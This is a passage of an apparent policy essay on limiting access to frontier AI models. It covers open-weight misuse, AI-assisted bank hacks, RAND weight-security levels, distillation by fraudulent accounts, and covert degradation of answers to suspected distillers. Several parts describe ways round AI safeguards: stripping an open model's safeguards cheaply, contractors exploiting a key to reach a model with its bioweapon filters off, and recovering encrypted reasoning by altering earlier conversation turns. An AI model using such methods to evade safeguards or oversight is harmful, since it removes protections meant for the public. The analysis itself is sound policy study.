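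The department first used this power to ban a product in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It stopped Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and, from the end of September, from updating copies that Americans already had. People who kept using the software faced no legal penalty, but they had a good reason to switch because antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats.

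That method would work badly against open weights, since a downloaded model needs no updates and will work the same way years later. Its knowledge would go out of date, but users can fix that by fine-tuning it or connecting it to a search engine. To stop people from using their existing copies, Commerce would have to prohibit use itself and then find the users. Such a ban could also face the free-speech objections described earlier. The exemption for informational materials may apply too, because the 2019 order relies on the same emergency-powers law as most sanctions.

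As of early December 2026, Commerce doesn't appear to have used this power against an AI model. A more likely first step would be a ban on selling or commercially hosting a particular model, which would apply to cloud providers and most companies without making hobbyists offenders.

### Misuse without an off switch

The limits of these remedies matter most when someone uses a copy to attack other people. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model would cost a few thousand dollars. They also cite an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that the model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The estimate doesn't show how many people have removed the safeguards, but a small criminal group could afford to. Zhipu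 could cut such a group off from its own service, but that wouldn't affect the group's copy.

A series of attacks on South Korean financial companies in September and October 2026 is the committees' main example of the danger. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, counted seven affected companies and more than 67,000 people whose information leaked. Shinhan Bank reported 25,727 affected customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000. Some stolen records included loan applications and credit limits, which could help a fraudster pose convincingly as a customer's bank.

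Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that automates the search for security weaknesses. The House committees, citing public reports, say a DeepSeek model powered it. Park mentions ARTEX but doesn't name a model. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, quotes President Lee Jae Myung as saying that people can now use AI to hack easily "even without specialized skills".

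ARTEX is open source, so its developers had no way to stop the attacker from using it. Whether DeepSeek could have intervened depends on how the attacker ran the model. DeepSeek could have closed the account of an attacker who paid for its hosted service, and might have logs that identify the customer, but it could do nothing if the attacker used downloaded weights. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker was still unidentified on 7 October. The attacks are therefore good evidence of a serious danger but weaker evidence that open weights caused it.

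South Korean regulators concentrated on the banks. They sent about 500 financial companies a list of internet addresses used in the attacks and ordered emergency security checks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. They also blamed weak authentication and the amount of data companies kept. Shinhan took more than 15 hours to notice its breach, and KB Kookmin Bank took nearly 68. Faster detection might have limited the damage whatever model the attacker used, and banks could improve it without anyone recalling a model.

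### Whether partial enforcement is enough

Supporters of use bans reply that a rule doesn't have to reach every copy. Large companies have the most customers, handle the most sensitive data and are easy for regulators to find. They also respond to fairly mild pressure. Cursor, for example, planned to explore phasing out Chinese models although no law required it to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security favour this sort of approach, according to Outlook India. They suggest publishing what officials learn about the security risks of Chinese AI and adopting procurement rules that discourage government suppliers from using it.

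This reply is convincing if the danger comes from the model's effect on its lawful users. Suppose 1,000 organisations of similar size run a model that sometimes writes insecure code. If a ban persuades 950 of them to stop, it removes about 95 percent of the danger, and it hardly matters that the other 50 are hard to find. But if the danger comes from five criminal groups among those 50, the ban prevents none of the attacks, even though it still reduces use of the model by 95 percent.

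Partial enforcement might still deter attackers with few skills, who may depend on a popular website or a ready-made service and may give up if both disappear, though a skilled group will find another copy. Judging a ban only by how many companies obey would also be a mistake, because lawful users pay for it. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren, so companies have a strong reason to look for loopholes.

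Published figures are not good enough to settle how much of the use of open-weight models rules can reach, since download counts and OpenRouter traffic are only partial evidence. Cloud companies could fill much of the gap by reporting how many tokens they process for customers on each major open-weight model, without naming the customers. A confidential survey of businesses could cover the models they run on their own machines. Hosting sites could report how many separate accounts download a model and how quickly copies reappear after a removal.

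Misuse should be measured separately, because attackers may run models differently from other users. When police investigate an AI-assisted attack, they could record which model the attacker used and whether it ran on the developer's service, a rented machine or the attacker's own computer. Rules for cloud providers would be very useful if most serious attacks ran on rented machines, even with millions of private copies in circulation. If most ran on the attackers' own hardware, governments would have to rely on better defences and on decisions made before a model is published.

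## Can access be limited before a model spreads?

While a provider holds the only copy of a model's weights, it can decide who uses the model. Estimates from 2026 suggest that this control lasts between three months and a year, until someone publishes open weights for a model that is about as capable. Theft of the weights could end it much sooner, and distillation probably shortens it. Whether limiting access is worthwhile depends mainly on how much defenders get done in that time.

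### RAND's five security levels

Most people who discuss the theft of weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways of getting at the weights, including guessing a password, bribing an employee and breaking in with guns. It also sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and describes a security level (SL) to match each class.

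| Level | Whom it should probably stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor login, records of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
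| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. SL3 is harder because an employee may already have the password. RAND mainly recommends letting staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, so a researcher can run the model but can't open the file. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

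At SL4, hardware caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit link, but would take 18 days at one megabyte a second. The slower speed still allows roughly 250,000 tokens of answers a second. Some of the experts thought such caps would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they would achieve little and badly disrupt normal use.

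SL5 requires keeping weights on an isolated network, which conflicts with serving a model to customers over the internet. RAND made an exception for weights in commercial use and called for research into special hardware to protect them. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for that level, came out in 2026.

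### Where the leading laboratories stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), so outsiders can't check how the assessors reached them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)). Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

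Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security between about SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do. It reserves SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch objects that these are only recommendations, without the details to make them credible, and that they don't show what level Google has reached.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) divides SL3 into 262 controls and estimates that a company could introduce them in six to 12 months. Higher security levels reduce productivity much more, because the measures that hinder thieves also slow down researchers.

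In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of its weights, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over Chinese models, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts at six to 12 months. Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were.

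According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. This is only mildly reassuring, because several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. In 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI said it had learned of an attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen (TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*). It is unclear from the account whether this included model weights.

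Theft by a state might not spread the model much further. A spy agency would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, while a criminal or an angry employee might post it online. These threats need different defences, and SL3 deals mainly with criminals and employees.

Guarding the weights file also doesn't protect the methods used to develop the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that an engineer can give away an important training technique in a short conversation. A rival with enough chips could use that technique to build a similar model without the original weights.

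### Releasing a model to trusted partners first

A provider can also stagger access to a hosted model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix holes in important software. In June, it offered a later model in two tiers with the same weights, Mythos 5 for partners and the more heavily filtered Fable 5 for everyone else (rud.is, 2026).

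The strictest tier allows no outside access. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a stronger internal model, called Model 2 in its August risk report, which it doesn't plan to release. Anthropic told Axios that it often trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell, so keeping Model 2 internal may have been ordinary research practice. Nobody outside the company can distil such a model, though a thief could still take its weights.

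The security of a partner scheme depends on the partners and on everyone else who has access. An unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Project Glasswing began, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the same breach. A few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

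Anthropic learned of the breach from an outsider's tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the weights. The episode casts doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice intruders, but it supports keeping a dangerous model hosted, because the company could still shut the intruders out. Shutting them out would not have helped if they had already downloaded the weights.

Some evidence suggests that the public tier's filters work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cyberattacks between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people misused Claude. All of the attacks involved the company's weaker models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But it could count only the misuse it detected, and Fable had been on sale for less than three months.

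Governments have started to help choose AI companies' customers. According to National Law Review, OpenAI has given the US government the right to approve certain customers. The arrangement gives the company access to intelligence about buyers that it couldn't gather alone. It also gives officials a way to favour or punish particular companies without publishing a rule.

### Chinese-owned customers in Singapore

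Screening by country is simple if the customer is honest about where it is, but large companies operate in many countries. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, discussed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts what the Pentagon buys but doesn't bar American companies from selling to those firms' subsidiaries.

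| Provider | Hong Kong | Chinese-owned companies in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Allows its services | Allows them, but forbids distillation |
| OpenAI | Restricts access | Allows some, where it thinks it can enforce its protections |
| Anthropic | Restricts access | Has refused majority Chinese-owned companies since September 2025 |

Google and OpenAI have a reasonable case for serving overseas subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Singapore may want a chatbot for its shoppers there, and if an American provider refuses, it can use a Chinese model. But a provider can't see what happens to an answer after the subsidiary receives it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI enforced its rule by suspending API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, but the answers had already gone out.

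Anthropic's stricter ownership rule stops only customers who apply under their own names. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in legitimate use. Better identity checks would make it harder to open so many accounts, but a reseller can pass every check and then sell its access to someone who couldn't.

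### The comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council compares this with the trade in spyware, software that secretly reads a target's phone. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and related technology, added spyware to their control list. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely. Vendors responded by setting up subsidiaries where the rules were less strict. After export controls restricted the Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, it used a company outside Israel to reach European customers.

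The think tank concludes that controls on named companies and countries will always be out of date. It wants rules that cover the whole chain of resellers and customers and require disclosure of who ultimately owns each one. It also recommends tracking executives and owners who move from a restricted company to a new one, screening American investment in offensive AI, and working with allied governments.

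The comparison with the spyware trade is useful, but spyware sellers move to escape the rules, while in the AI cases the buyers do. Only a handful of companies sell access to the best closed models, and they can cut off customers they distrust. That should make AI access easier to control than spyware, at least until Chinese models are good enough that buyers no longer need American ones.

The Atlantic Council's proposal to build on the Affiliates Rule also needs more legal backing than the Council suggests. The rule would extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but BIS has paused it until November 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Even in force, it would share the Entity List's weakness against hosted models, because it could stop a subsidiary in Singapore from getting a server but not from buying a hosted model's answers.

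### Making distillation harder

Each provider can watch for suspicious patterns of use but sees only its own part of a campaign. An operator that spreads its queries over several companies and cloud services may look harmless to each one, so providers would do better to share internet addresses, reseller names and the timing of suspicious queries.

Antitrust law makes AI companies cautious about coordinating, because competitors who discuss which customers to refuse can look like a cartel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate somewhat through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that uncertainty about the law was limiting the information they shared. Just Security argues that courts would probably accept narrow sharing of security information after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. Company lawyers still have to judge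 each case separately, which is slow.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for fixing this. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote a protection into law the next year. *Just Security* proposes the same protection for sharing information about distillation. A sensible exemption would have to be narrow. Passing on a fraudulent reseller's address is easy to defend, but if all three companies agreed to refuse a customer they had wrongly suspected, that customer would lose access to all of their models.

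Providers can also make each answer less useful as training material. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable to a student model because it shows the steps as well as the result. Anthropic therefore encrypts Claude's reasoning, but some users found a way to recover it by altering earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic describes a change meant to make this harder in a notice to customers. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest users of a way to check how the model reached its answer.

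Access limits don't stop a developer from getting a model's answers second-hand. Foreign developers have been buying records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). To the provider, these conversations look like ordinary customer use.

IAPS, a think tank, doubts that companies can solve the problem alone, since resellers earn more by selling more access and a distiller loses very little when an account is closed. It suggests that NIST, the US standards agency, set minimum defensive standards, mainly to help smaller providers and cloud platforms. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) expects information sharing to help a little but thinks Chinese laboratories will be fully committed to getting around it. He considers chip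 controls more effective.

The benefit of preventing distillation is uncertain. IAPS notes that a teacher model's answers don't always improve a student model, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, an important source of recent progress. But Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling other companies' models, which suggests that their answers are useful.

### Worse answers without notice

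In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend more than blocking accounts. According to Help Net Security, they suggest that providers vary the answers they give to suspected distillers, shorten the reasoning, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. For confirmed distillers, providers could alter the answers themselves. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

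If a provider closes an account, the operator knows at once and opens another. If the provider secretly gives worse answers instead, an operator who doesn't notice may spend weeks collecting poor training data. But The Next Web objects that every false alarm means an ordinary customer gets worse answers "with no way to know".

As with tests on finished models, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. If 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others would flag 22,500 accounts correctly and almost 50,000 wrongly. Wrongly flagged customers who used the model to write emails would lose little, but a wrongly flagged company that used it to check medical device software could make a dangerous mistake, and nobody would think to blame the provider.

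Some of the agencies' suggestions are much safer than others. A correct answer reached by an unusual route does little harm to someone who only wants the answer, but a weaker model can get the answer wrong. A provider could limit its secret measures to changes that don't affect accuracy, and use open ones, such as a lower query limit or a request for identification, until it has strong evidence.

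*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic has already backed away from the related practice of restricting AI research without alerting the user. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect objected that developers wouldn't have known whether they were breaking the rules. He also warned that companies that test models for safety and reliability might unknowingly have published results for a deliberately weakened model.

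### Who pays for restricted access

Foreign defenders are among the first to be hurt by limits on access. In July 2026 Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review. Attackers work across borders, as the thefts from South Korean banks that autumn showed, and a bank in Seoul runs much of the same software as one in New York. The Seoul bank benefits when an American institution with access finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, but it can't use the model to check its own systems. At the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight.

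Academic researchers have a similar problem. Trusted-partner schemes suit large companies with security departments and contracts, but a doctoral student in Nairobi may not belong to an institution that an American provider recognises. She can study an open-weight model instead, but it will usually be months behind the one she wants to study.

Restricting access also reduces users' privacy. A provider that screens its customers collects identity documents and ownership records, and one that looks for misuse has to examine what people ask the model. The NTIA, a US government agency, notes that people who run a model on their own machines needn't share data with its developer, which matters in medicine and finance. But the developer then can't notice misuse, so a government that wants the full benefit of monitoring has to accept some loss of confidentiality for users.

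Restricting access also gives a few companies the power to decide who counts as trusted, and some of the people they turn away are their competitors. Brown said Anthropic's research restrictions felt like an attempt to "pull the ladder up". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly argues that Amodei's plans for slowing AI development would protect established companies by imposing costly rules. A provider can restrict access for honest safety reasons and still profit from doing so. Published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company would make abuse harder, though they would also slow approvals.

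### How long the delay lasts

All these costs buy a limited period, and the estimates of its length vary a good deal.

| Date | Who estimated it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek | Its own V4 with the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best models | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 months |
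| November 2026 | Dario Amodei | Chinese models with American ones | 6 to 12 months |

The estimates vary partly because of who is measuring. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to make the gap look small, and CAISI, the US government's testing office, put it two to five months higher than DeepSeek did for the same family of models. Amodei was comparing countries, which is slightly different from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The gap also depends on the skill being measured. National Law Review reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard when it came out in July, so there was briefly no gap for that kind of work.

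A gap in overall ability can therefore be a poor guide to how long one dangerous ability stays restricted. Mythos gives a more direct measure. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview in April, and the public got the filtered Fable 5 in June. By September, according to the finding the House committees cited, Zhipu's newest open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The partners had about two months before the public got a comparable model, and about five months before anyone could get the same exploit-building ability without filters.

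The value of a five-month delay depends on how quickly defenders can reduce the danger. Suppose that defenders with early access repair half of the remaining serious holes in important software every two months. After five months, about 18 percent would be left. If vaccines and better surveillance halved the danger from engineered viruses every three years, 91 percent of it would remain after five months. The delay would therefore help greatly against hackers but very little against bioterrorists. Protecting against bioterrorists would require a much longer restriction, or a permanent one.

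### Measuring what the delay achieves

Trusted partners could supply most of the missing evidence. They could report how many serious security holes they found with a restricted model, and how many of the affected machines had been patched by the time an open-weight model caught up. The second number matters more, because attackers can still exploit a hole on any machine that hasn't been patched.

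A provider with more suitable applicants than it can admit at once could also test the effect of early access by admitting them in random order, then comparing break-ins at the organisations that got the model early with those at the organisations that waited. Serious break-ins are rare, so the experiment would need hundreds of organisations. But applicants already wait for access, and choosing the order by lottery would take little extra effort.

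Police and security companies could record whether attacks of a particular kind increase after an open-weight model gains the relevant skill. If attacks on banks rose sharply within weeks of such a release, earlier restrictions on access had probably been preventing some attacks. If they didn't rise, either attackers already had what they needed or the model helped them less than people feared.

The drawbacks of limiting access also need to be measured. Providers could publish how many applicants they refuse and from which countries, how long approval takes, and how many suspensions they later reverse. CAISI could measure the gap separately for hacking, biology and other dangerous skills, with the open-weight models' safeguards removed. A government could then at least weigh protecting its own banks for five months against excluding other countries' banks for that time.
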